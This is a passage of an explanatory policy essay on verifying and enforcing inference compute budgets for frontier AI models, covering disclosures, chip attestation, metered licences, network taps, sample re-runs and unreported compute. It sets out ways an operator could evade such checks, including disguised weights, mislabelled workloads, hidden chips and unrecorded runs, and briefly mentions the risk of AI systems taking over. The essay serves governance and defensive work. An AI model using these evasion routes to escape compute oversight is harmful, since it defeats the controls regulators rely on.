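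A developer's own coding agents should count toward the budget. Anthropic sells the same kind of work to customers through Claude Code, where it would count. If internal agents were exempt, a developer could run as many copies as its chips allowed while everyone else's access was limited. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, warned in an August 2026 report that a widening gap between the models companies use internally and those available to the public could concentrate power in a company. Counting coding agents would also limit safety research, since some of them do it. Mint reports that safety research used about 12% of the compute for Anthropic's AI-driven research and development in a sample week in July.

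### Compute allocation disclosures

Anyone who wanted to enforce these rules would need a record of everything the developer's chips do. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed one. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests that AI companies regularly report how they use their compute and that outside auditors check the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the procedure:

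1. The company logs every workload, with its owner or account, the type of chip, the time and the chip-hours used. For inference, it also logs the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. It keeps the text as well, except where it has agreed not to retain a customer's data. For research jobs, it logs the code and datasets, with links to any agents or further jobs that each one started.
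2. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours.
3. AI systems and human reviewers classify each workload by whether it contributes to "capabilities", meaning that it helps make models more capable. Work that also improves safety still counts as capabilities.
4. The company estimates how much compute was idle, including spare machines, downtime and new racks that it hasn't started using.
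5. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. The report gives the conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and descriptions of, for example, 30 projects outside capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute.
6. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

The conversion ratios in step 2 can noticeably change the result. Suppose a company trains on new chips and serves customers on an equal number of old ones. Serving takes 33% of its compute if it counts each new chip as two old ones, and 25% if it counts each as three.

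The random sample in step 5 is a reasonable check on careless labelling. If a tenth of the compute labelled as something other than capabilities were really capabilities work, there would be a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 descriptions covered a mislabelled project. But the company writes the descriptions, so a reader might not notice the wrong label.

Dean and Larsen illustrate the report with a made-up company. In the version on the project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) show how the split might change if the company moved compute away from capabilities research. Both columns are illustrative:

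| Use of compute | Before | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first column, in which about 6% of research compute goes to work outside capabilities, is close to Anthropic's real figures. According to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic reported that about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety in the July sample week, and that it counted work as capability if it served both aims equally.

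A published split of this kind wouldn't show whether a model was within an inference budget, because it divides internal inference between the two research categories, which also include training. The log behind the split would be much more useful, because it lists the model and the tokens for each inference job. But the proposed entries for research jobs have no field for the model, so an auditor adding up one model's use could miss rollouts that a company logged as part of a training job.

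### The estimated error of 6%

Dean and Larsen concede that the basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have a strong reason to cheat. Executives could lie, and employees could mislead their leaders. Dean and Larsen worry most that a company could, without explicitly lying, benefit from work done on compute outside its records or classify capabilities research as something else. They want each report to state explicitly that the company is doing neither, which might prompt its board to investigate before signing.

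Lifland divides the auditor's task similarly. The auditor has to check that the compute it can see follows the claimed allocation, and that the company isn't using compute the auditor can't see. Logs alone can't establish the second point, which requires evidence from the chips and data centres.

Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could hold the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. They base this number on their analysis of attacks and countermeasures, not on a trial in which auditors tried to catch a dishonest company. They add that they published the plan relatively quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

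An error of that size would matter more for some limits than for others. If the error is 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 20% for capabilities could be using 26%, nearly a third more than it reports. If inference takes half of the company's compute, hiding the same amount would make a model's true use up to 12% higher than reported. A monthly budget could include a safety margin to cover that.

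An inference budget would also avoid the most subjective part of the procedure, which is deciding whether an experiment was safety research or capabilities research. An auditor would only have to determine whether a chip was running the model or updating its weights. The split between internal and external use would matter less too, because both would count toward the budget, so a developer would gain nothing by disguising its own agents as a customer.

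*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* predicts that verifying only aggregate figures, such as the ratio of training to inference compute, won't be enough for agreements between rivals such as the United States and China. An inference budget is also an aggregate figure, so the same doubt applies when the developer is a state or has a state's help.

### Moving compute from research to customers

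The AI Futures Project wants these disclosures mainly so that companies can slow down, or "pace", the development of more capable AI. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI research. Larsen and Dean propose reducing capabilities research and using the freed chips for customers and safety. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI systems rapidly building better ones) by a year. They expect that a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking over, and they would use it to prepare more durable policies.

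The project's August proposal might reserve 70% of compute for outside customers and perhaps another 25% for safety research. Auditors would check that companies published the code and results of this research, with limited exceptions, so that they wouldn't have to judge what counts as safety. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay for it but share the benefits with its competitors.

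IFP's version would start with identifying which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, policy would encourage it to move chips and staff to inference, new applications or safety. One of IFP's criteria is that any such policy should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.

A budget on all inference would do nearly the opposite. In the illustrative split, the shift raises customer use from 21 to 52 of every 100 units of compute, counting the part that feeds into training. Customer use and the misuse classifiers together then take 63 units of inference. If a regulator had limited the company's inference to 40 units, the other 23 would have to go to research that involves no inference, or sit idle. Any inference inside the two research categories would also count toward the limit, leaving less for customers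 and classifiers.

The plans to shift compute are based on the view that research is the main danger, because it produces models that nobody has yet learned to control, while customers use models that already exist. If the main danger is instead the number of copies of an existing model that are running, giving customers two and a half times as much compute increases that danger.

More compute for customers can also mean more compute for AI research. Lifland points out that a developer could use another company's public models for its own research. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on customer data, but ordinary coding help from another developer's model would be much harder to separate from other customer use.

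In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof favours combining restrictions on research compute that change over time with a tax on deployment that depends on a model's capabilities. A regulator could similarly combine a cap on capabilities research with an inference budget, but some chips would then sit idle. Companies that agreed to either limit among themselves would face the same antitrust risk as sellers who organised their own cap, and Holland & Knight warn that existing US legal exemptions offer only partial protection.

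### What outsiders can see today

California's SB 53 covers internal use more directly than most AI laws. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The state's public records law does not give the public a right to see these summaries. The act does not require developers to report how much inference they run.

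Dean and Larsen suggest putting compute disclosures in the SB 53 framework as a first step, because the law penalises misleading statements. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. Dean and Larsen want to move the disclosures into financial reports or a stricter regulation as soon as possible.

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute and known or estimated energy consumption, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. It doesn't require a running total of inference compute. Most of its rules start to apply when a company puts a model on the market. According to a recital, a developer's duties shouldn't apply to a model it uses purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and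 don't affect people's rights. Once a model with systemic risk is on the market, the developer must assess risks from its development as well as its use, but this assessment doesn't produce a compute figure.

Embedded evaluators may learn more than either law reveals. These are independent specialists who work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with them, and that a White House accord on superintelligence advocates similar steps across the industry. He also wants legislation on embedded evaluators. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic planned to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access to internal processes, systems and data. Holland & Knight give METR, a nonprofit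 that tests AI models, as an example of a suitable organisation.

An evaluator with employee-like access could probably compare the job schedules of the main clusters with the company's reported use. Evaluators who mainly assess models and safety practices might not make this comparison unless their agreement with the company covers compute. Employee-like access also has limits, because most employees of a large company don't know about every cluster it rents.

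## Counting compute at the chip and the data centre

Under a cap, the companies that supply the usage records described so far would gain by understating them. Hardware is a separate source of evidence. Accelerators contain performance counters, circuits that engineers use to see how many operations a chip has done and how often it has read from memory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists these counters as one of five sources of data about a chip's work, along with the contents of its memory, the instructions it receives, its network traffic and its power use.

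A counter doesn't identify the model, though. Software sends the chip short programs called kernels, such as one that multiplies two tables of numbers, and the counter counts their operations in the same way whether the chip is running a commercial model, training a new one or simulating the weather. After a day at 40% utilisation, an H100's counter would show about 3.5 × 10^19 operations, which could have come from one model or several.

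Monitoring software for whole data centres has the same gap. In December 2025 Nvidia announced an opt-in service that lets operators track power use, utilisation and errors across their GPUs. These figures could help an auditor check a company's chip-hours, but they don't show which model used the chips. Operators also install the software themselves, so they could hide some chips by leaving it off those machines.

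### Binding a count to a model

Attestation could supply the missing label. Many chips contain a secret key that their owner can't easily extract. The chip uses this key to sign statements about itself, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a statement came from that chip and hasn't been altered. Modern GPUs can already prove their identity this way, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, and developers have demonstrated it on H100s for security purposes.

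For a compute budget, the signed statement would have to cover both the amount of work and the model that did it. One way to do this would be:

1. The developer registers a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights.
2. When a server starts, its hardware signs a record of the software it has loaded. An inspector can then confirm that the server is running approved metering software.
3. The metering software calculates the fingerprint of the weights as they load.
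4. It counts the operations or tokens while the model runs, and signs a statement that pairs the total with the fingerprint.

In 2025, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were building similar systems to record how a model was trained. According to Petrie and Aarne, EQTY Lab's design uses keys in the server's main processor and GPU to sign a record of the starting software, and a temporary key to sign the code and data that the operator loads later.

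The third step is hard because memory holds only numbers, so the operator has to declare which of them are weights. A dishonest operator could load the registered file, let the software fingerprint it, and then run a different model labelled as input data. Baker and colleagues suggest checking whether the code and the movement of data match the declaration, but they list disguised weights as an unsolved problem. Even if the operator is honest, a fingerprint identifies only one exact file, so the regulator would need a register of which files share a budget.

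Attestation also covers only the work done under the approved software. The operator could restart a server with ordinary software, run the model for a day and produce no statement. Baker and colleagues propose a firmware update that permanently enables secure boot, which blocks unapproved system software. The chip would also keep a tamper-resistant count of the statements it had signed, so an inspector who received only 90 could see that the chip had signed 100.

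All of this depends on secure chips. Confidential Computing, the feature that Nvidia's GPUs use to protect and attest a workload, covered only a single server in early 2025, and Nvidia did not claim that it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of this technology. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

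Petrie and Aarne think this level of security may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a large effort to attack its own chips. They don't think it is enough against a state with unrestricted access to the hardware.

### Workload receipts

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a more ambitious design, which adds a second, simpler processor to monitor the AI chip. This "guarantee processor" would sit between the chip and the outside world, inside the same tamper-proof enclosure, and could read the data and instructions going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the keys. It could also disable the chip permanently. The design would be open source so that rival governments could inspect it for hidden functions.

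The guarantee processor would issue signed receipts stating what data the chip processed, how, and what came out. A receipt for inference would presumably contain the number of operations, the chip's identity, the time, and fingerprints of the weights, input and output.

Processors could combine receipts without passing on all the details. Petrie and colleagues give the example of three devices that contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a result. A combined receipt could state only the total, X + Y + Z FLOP, or only that the total was below some limit L. A developer could therefore prove that a model had stayed within its monthly budget without revealing exactly how much compute it had used.

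Petrie and colleagues designed their count mainly for training, where counting is much harder. To find the total compute behind a set of weights, each processor has to track every other chip whose results reached it, without counting any chip twice. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full log of the kernels would take about 10 kilobytes a second per accelerator, or a gigabyte a second for 100,000 accelerators. An inference budget needs much less record-keeping, since each processor only has to keep a running total for each fingerprint and the regulator can add up the totals.

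To detect work that has no receipt, both groups of researchers compare the receipts with the data centre's capacity. Suppose a site has 100,000 accelerators, which can supply 2.4 million chip-hours a day. Receipts for the capped model cover 1.5 million chip-hours, and receipts for other work cover 600,000. Chips were idle or under repair for another 200,000. That leaves 100,000 chip-hours, about 4% of the total, unexplained. A cautious regulator could count all of these towards the capped model's use, raising its recorded total by almost 7%.

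Idle time would need evidence too, because an operator could report secret work as downtime. An operator could also attribute the capped model's hours to another model by overstating that model's work. Baker and colleagues warn that it could do this by, for example, declaring the same job more times than it ran.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to build guarantee processors into all the leading designs, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones at the frontier. To save time, they suggest adding the processor to existing servers, for example by replacing the network card, which already handles traffic between servers and can read the accelerator's memory. Some data-centre companies already fit their own network cards. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, a prototype monitored a chip through detailed power measurements,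 but nobody had built the full system.

### Licences that run out

Metered licensing, usually called offline licensing, limits the work a chip can do in future, whereas receipts record work it has already done. Each licence permits a fixed amount of work, and the chip stops when it has used that up.

The most detailed design comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*. The licence is a small file containing an allowance, the identity of one chip and a serial number, signed with the regulator's private key. The chip handles it as follows:

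1. When it starts up or runs out of allowance, the chip looks for an unused licence in its memory. If it finds none, it refuses to compute and asks for one.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the signature is genuine.
3. It records the serial number in secure memory, so the owner can't use the licence again, and adds the allowance to its meter.
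4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and returns to the first step.

Petrie's meter counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work, because its purpose was to switch chips on or off rather than to measure their output. The example licence allows 10^15 cycles. At 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100, it lasts about a week. A chip that spends half its time waiting for memory uses up the licence as fast as one working at its peak.

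A regulator could still use such licences to guarantee that a model stays within its compute budget, by assuming that every chip runs at full speed. An H100 running at its 16-bit peak of 10^15 FLOP/s does about 6 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The earlier example of 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP over 30 days would therefore cover about 440,000 of these licences, enough to run 100,000 chips all month. Because chips rarely reach their peak, the model would get much less compute than its budget allowed. A meter that counts operations would avoid leaving that budget unused. *How to not build AGI*, the chapter of Keep the Future Human that proposes the two caps, suggests metering inference in time, FLOP or possibly tokens.

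These licences resemble the leases that sellers would draw from a shared budget, except that the chip itself would stop when its licence ran out. Short licences would give the regulator closer control, but they are hard to combine with existing hardware. Petrie suggests recording used licences in the chip's fuses, which can change only once, and guesses that a chip may have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence used one bit, 100 spare bits would last nearly two years with weekly licences and about four days with hourly ones. The chip could instead send the regulator a fresh random number with each request and accept only a reply that includes it. This needs no permanent record, but the chip must be able to reach the regulator, at least through its owner.

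Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could build a first version in three months and a more robust one in six, and could use a firmware update to add it to chips already sold. Nvidia's public description of the H100 implies that the chip has the necessary firmware checks, protection against reinstalling old firmware, and some secure memory. A version with stronger hardware protection would take two to four years. Without that protection, someone with the right equipment could make a chip accept altered firmware by disturbing its voltage as it checks a signature. Petrie argues that such attacks would be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

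### Tying a licence to one model

On its own, a metered licence covers everything the chip does. A company with licences for 100,000 chips could run the capped model on all of them or on none. There are at least three ways to make the licence depend on the model.

The regulator could renew licences only after seeing receipts for the previous ones. Baker and colleagues describe a version of this, as do Petrie and Aarne. The regulator would read the receipts, subtract the capped model's share from its budget and refuse further licences once the budget ran out, so the chip wouldn't need to recognise a model. But the refusal would also stop every other model on those chips, unless the company agreed to remove the capped model first.

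A second option is to write the model's fingerprint into the licence and have the chip meter that model's compute separately. The company could then keep using the same chips for other work after the model's budget ran out. However, the chip would have to check which weights it is running, which raises all the difficulties described above.

The third is to encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can read them. Petrie and colleagues propose this to let other countries or companies run a model without being able to copy it or remove its safeguards. The same system could release the decryption key together with an allowance. Every running copy would then be metered, because a chip without a meter couldn't read the weights. The developer could still avoid the meter if it had kept an unencrypted copy. To prevent this, it would have to train the model on protected chips that never release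 the weights in readable form.

### Who would hold the keys

Anyone with the regulator's private key could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed it could eventually shut down every chip that depended on it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) recommends requiring several independent parties to sign each licence, so that stealing one party's key would not be enough to issue one. It also recommends using different keys for different batches of chips and keeping encrypted backups in several countries or regions. Licences would remain valid for days, giving engineers time to restore a broken connection or carry new licences to the site by hand.

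Petrie would not let chip manufacturers decide who gets a licence, since they might want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing one. They could, however, deliver licences that a regulator had approved. Manufacturers would still sign the firmware, so someone who stole a manufacturer's key, or an employee who added a back door, could disable the whole scheme.

Supporters of a pause in AI development see the power to withhold licences as the main attraction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls it a "controllable pause button" that would work even on chips already in use. Chip owners may see this power as a threat, especially if a foreign government is among the signatories. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) mentions a milder version in which a chip without a licence keeps running at reduced capacity.

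Baker and colleagues propose a compromise for rival states. A small set of chips belonging to the inspected country would approve its licences, and foreign inspectors would monitor all communication with those chips. The inspectors would learn how much work each licence allowed but couldn't refuse one. They could therefore use the licences to measure compute against a budget but not to enforce it, and other countries would have to respond to an overrun by diplomatic or legal means.

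### Power meters and network taps

An inspector who doesn't trust the chips can measure them from outside. Power meters can give the chip-hours, but converting their readings into operations is unreliable.

Baker and colleagues suggest another use of the readings that avoids the conversion. A workload's power use rises and falls in a pattern as the chips alternate between arithmetic, memory access and communication. The inspector would run the declared workload on similar hardware and compare its pattern with the one from the data centre. Any chip-hours that didn't match a declared workload would need explaining.

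Pattern matching could fail if an operator found a way to produce the same pattern with fewer chips and used the rest for something else. Baker and colleagues don't know how practical that would be. A budget for a single model also requires telling one large language model from another of similar size, and pattern matching would probably be worse at that than at telling training from inference.

Network taps, which copy data as they travel along a cable, collect more specific evidence. A tap between a chip and its memory would reveal almost everything, but it would have to handle terabytes a second on some of the most closely integrated parts of the machine. Connections between servers carry about 100 gigabytes a second and are easier to modify. Even there, a tap that saved everything would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to keep random samples or process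 the data immediately.

For inference, much of the important evidence takes little storage. The example limit of 10^20 FLOP/s allowed 1.3 × 10^15 tokens in 30 days. At four bytes per token, a complete record of the text would take about 5 petabytes. That fits on 260 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, which is very little equipment for a company running 250,000 accelerators.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* bases its design on such records. Taps copy the traffic and calculate a hash (a short fingerprint) of each piece. The inspector receives only the signed hashes, while the operator stores the text. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random, and the operator must produce the matching text. Because any change to the text would change its hash, the operator can't rewrite the record after learning which parts the inspector wants to see.

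The design is meant for rival states, neither of which is expected to trust the other's chips. Several simple taps from different suppliers would therefore calculate the same hashes and compare results. Cameras or guards would watch the equipment, and the check would run on computers with no outside connection. The target cost is less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. The design is still a working draft, and experts are invited to find mistakes in it.

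Taps also need software to interpret what they record. The inspector has to show that a cluster ran only the declared program, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

### Re-running a random sample

A record may state that a particular model produced an answer of 1,000 tokens from a given question. To check it, an inspector can run the same model on the same question and compare the answers. Checking every record this way would double the compute, but a small random sample is enough to make widespread cheating risky:

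chance of finding at least one false record = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Here f is the share of records that are false and k is the number the inspector checks. If 1% of records are false, 300 random checks will catch at least one with 95% probability. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the number of records, so 300 is enough whether the records cover a million answers or a billion. If only 1 in 1,000 records is false, catching at least one with the same probability takes about 3,000 checks.

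The formula assumes above all that the operator recorded every workload. An operator that runs the model without recording it can pass any number of checks, because the inspector can only sample recorded workloads. Inspectors therefore have to combine sampling with taps that the operator can't bypass, or compare the recorded work with the capacity of the chips.

The operator must also commit to the records before learning which ones the inspector will choose, and each check must detect a false record whenever the inspector examines one. If a check detects false records only half the time, the chance of success with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%.

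The formula also counts records rather than compute. One record may cover a short chat reply and another a day's work by an agent. An operator could therefore hide a lot of compute in less than 1% of the records if the false ones were very large. Inspectors could reduce this problem by making each record's chance of being chosen proportional to the chip time it accounts for.

The inspector needs the model's weights to re-run anything, but no developer would hand them over. Baker and colleagues propose doing the re-runs on a small "trusted cluster". The inspector would supply and secure the computers, and the developer would control the room and everything that left it. The cluster might report only whether each record passed or failed, so that the inspector couldn't use it to extract the weights.

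### Getting the same answer twice

Re-running works best if the same input always gives the same output, but often it doesn't. Some of the variation is deliberate, because most services choose each token partly at random. An inspector can reproduce those choices if the operator records the seed, the number that starts its random number generator.

Rounding is harder to deal with. Chips round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A tiny difference can change which token scores highest, and the rest of the output may then differ too.

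In September 2025, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They sent one question 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with random token choice switched off, and got 80 different answers. They then rewrote the main calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the other requests, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds and the reproducible version took 42, though the researchers had not fully optimised it.

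Exact reproduction is therefore possible, at least on the same kind of chip and with the same software. Baker and colleagues also expect that controlling random hardware behaviour would add little overhead to inference. But a different type of chip can round numbers differently, and a large developer uses several types. The inspector would need some chips of each type, or a statistical test that allowed for small differences.

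Even rare mismatches would complicate enforcement. If one honest record in 1,000 failed to reproduce, a round of 300 checks would have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that a cheating operator could dismiss real evidence as a malfunction, while an inspector who treated every malfunction as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. It recommends that the two sides agree in advance how to investigate a mismatch.

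*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* concludes that inspectors would need to do at least one of three things to make sure that chips declared as running inference aren't secretly training a model: account for more than 95% of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or re-run outputs precisely enough to leave less than 0.01% of their capacity for hidden messages. According to the paper, no known demonstration reaches any of these levels.

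Accounting for 95% of the computation would be the most useful of the three for a compute budget. Wiping memory makes it harder to train in secret, because training has to build on earlier progress, but a server can reload a finished model and continue answering questions. The regulator could also lower the limit to allow for the missing 5%.

### Chips that can run only approved models

The methods so far try to find out what general-purpose chips are doing. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed changing the chips instead. Under their "hardwired pause", which might last ten years, manufacturers would make inference-only chips in place of chips that can train frontier models.

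William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, explained the idea in an interview with Nautilus. The new chips would heavily restrict some operations that training needs and inference doesn't, so training a frontier model on these chips would be impractical. Manufacturers could also make the chips run only models that had met a safety standard. Until the new chips had replaced the old ones, inspectors would have to register existing chips and verify that nobody was training on them.

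The proposal does not limit the amount of inference. Its supporters want people to keep the economic benefits of existing models, and an approved model could run on as many chips as its owner could buy. But a chip that checks for approval would have to identify the model it was running, which a metered licence for one model also requires. The same check could stop a model from running once it had used up its compute budget.

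Fithian's argument about cheating applies less well to inference. He estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which would be hard to disguise as something else. Inference can be divided into much smaller pieces. An operator could exceed a budget by 5% by using a few extra chips in each of many buildings, and all of those chips would be doing useful work.

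The most restrictive version of the idea builds one model into the chip. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an article by members of the group, mentions circuits that contain the design and weights of an approved model. Such a chip solves the labelling problem because it can run only the model it contains. A regulator could limit that model's inference on these chips by limiting how many the factory makes.

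Taalas, a Toronto startup, has built Meta's Llama 3.1 8B into a chip called the HC1, according to AI Central's *Hardwired*. Taalas reports about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, while the card draws about 200 watts. If each card served one user at a time, 10,000 cards could generate at most about 170 million tokens a second, whatever their owners did.

But Llama 3.1 8B is very small by current standards. Its 8 billion weights fill a chip of 815 square millimetres, close to the largest that manufacturers can normally make. At the same density, a model with 3 trillion weights would need about 375 chips. The HC1 also has some ordinary memory for small sets of extra weights that adjust the model, so customers can still fine-tune it. The regulator would have to decide whether the result counted as the same model. Developers also replace their leading models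 every few months, which makes a permanent copy a poor investment. Mint acknowledges this drawback and expects the chips to become more attractive if a pause stops new models.

### What is ready

| Method | Available now | Still a design or prototype | New hardware needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters and fleet monitoring | Counters in current chips; opt-in monitoring software announced by Nvidia | A trustworthy total for each model | None for basic monitoring |
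| Attestation | Signed proof of a chip's identity and starting software | Signed usage totals tied to weights | Probably, to resist physical attacks |
| Workload receipts | Limited certificates for attested software | Guarantee processors; one prototype measures power | Replacement network cards or new chips |
| Metered licences | The security features they need, on the H100 | The licensing firmware | A stronger version in new chips |
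| Power measurement | Ordinary meters | Matching power patterns to workloads | Finer sensors for more precision |
| Network taps | Some components | Secure taps and software to interpret their data | Taps, but no new AI chips |
| Re-running samples | Software for exact repetition in some settings | A complete audit on a trusted cluster | A small separate cluster |
| Inference-only chips | A chip containing one small model | Chips limited to approved frontier models | Yes |

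US law may soon require some chip security, but for a different purpose. The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced American chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3, the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century, but had not yet voted on the final version of this one.

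Accounts differ on what the act would require. A House committee's summary, reported in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, describes mandatory location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes a lighter rule that doesn't force companies to add location tracking or remote shut-off and accepts some existing business practices as security measures. Both accounts concern the committee's version, and Eastland reports that the bill has changed little in the latest negotiations.

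Neither account mentions counting operations or identifying models. Location checks could still help enforce a compute budget, because an inspector must know which chips are in a data centre before comparing receipts with its capacity.

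## Compute that no one reports

A model can run unreported only where someone has both its weights and enough chips. Smuggled chips don't add to the use of a closed model unless its weights leak, and stolen weights are of little use without chips to run them on. Most of the hardware methods described so far check sites that inspectors already know about. Compute outside those sites has six main sources, each needing its own remedy:

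| Source | Who could know | Trace it leaves | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified or isolated installations | The customer and a few of the developer's staff | Contracts and chip purchases | Deduct their capacity from the budget in advance |
| Open weights | Each host, for its own use | Advertised services and cloud bills | Limits on large hosts |
| Stolen weights | The thief, and perhaps the developer | A large transfer out of a data centre | Security |
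| Smuggled chips | The smugglers and the buyer | False papers and mismatched customs records | Tracking chips from the factory |
| Undeclared data centres | Builders, suppliers and staff | Construction, cooling and power use | Searches and inspections |
| Small devices | The owner | Usually none | A rough allowance, or exemption |

### Classified and isolated installations

Some customers run a model on machines with no outside connection, so its usage records can't reach a central counter. The developer knows it supplied the weights, and probably what hardware they were for, but may never learn how much the customer uses them. A bank could let an auditor check the usage records in person each month, but an intelligence agency probably wouldn't allow that.

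The amount of classified use is secret, and measuring it can reveal other secrets. A War on the Rocks article about limits on AI training points out that one cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who measured its utilisation could learn how quickly a state can mobilise compute and which sites support national security.

Harack, Trager and colleagues assume in *Verification for International AI Governance* that future treaties might have to cover even these uses. They conclude that states could verify rules on computation in data centres after a few years of serious effort. One scheme would need special verification hardware in the data centres and a separate facility that both sides trust to analyse the results.

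For a budget within one country, the regulator could use a cruder method, which is to assume that the isolated chips run the model at full speed all month and deduct that amount in advance. Under a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, 1,000 H100s would take up 1% of the budget and 50,000 would take up half. This would overstate the chips' use, but the regulator would only need to know how many there were.

### Stolen weights

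A model with 3 trillion weights stored at four bits each takes up 1.5 terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once someone has copied the file, neither the developer's meter nor its contracts with cloud companies cover the copy.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe monitoring every copy of a deployed model as difficult. They find it promising to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre, and then watch that data centre closely. To prevent secret training, they also suggest limiting how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips, while leaving enough capacity for text.

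Such a limit would also slow a theft, but a busy service sends out a lot of text. At four bytes per token, 5 × 10^7 output tokens a second come to 200 megabytes a second. A thief who could hide stolen data in 1% of that traffic could remove the 1.5-terabyte file in about nine days. The operator would therefore have to check the content of outgoing traffic as well as its volume.

Someone who stole the model could run it as much as their chips allowed. With 10,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, they could run it at 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 4% of the 10^20 limit. If the thief sold access openly, the developer might recognise its model from the answers, but if the thief used it privately, the hardware might be the only evidence.

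The regulator would also have to decide whether compute used by thieves counts against the developer's budget. If it did, the developer would lose sales each time it reported a theft, so it would have a good reason not to report any.

### Whether open weights end the budget

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, and has no contract with most of the people who run the model.

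The best open models are now months behind the best closed ones, which also weakens budgets for closed models. If the gap were six months, a budget on a new closed model would restrict access to its level of ability for about half a year. After that, anyone with enough chips could run an open model about as capable.

Some open models are small enough to run on a laptop, but the largest still need expensive hardware. At four bits per weight, a model with 3 trillion weights needs at least 19 H100s just to hold the weights, which means three eight-chip servers. US prosecutors describe one purchase of 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. At that price, three servers would cost about $840,000.

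A small host also pays more per token, because it serves fewer customers each time it reads the model's weights. Most users of a large open model will probably therefore buy access from a big host, which a regulator can find and limit. DeepSeek's traffic on OpenRouter, for example, is already public.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Limits on these five companies could therefore cover most of the hardware.

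But the remaining 29% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents is 5.8 million. At 40% utilisation, these could run one model at 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 23 times the 10^20 limit. The five large companies also rent out many of their chips as raw computing capacity, usually without knowing which model runs on them.

Stricter host limits would also cover a smaller share of the model's use, because customers could move to smaller hosts or other countries once the large hosts reached their limits. Someone who wanted to run thousands of agents unnoticed might avoid large hosts from the start.

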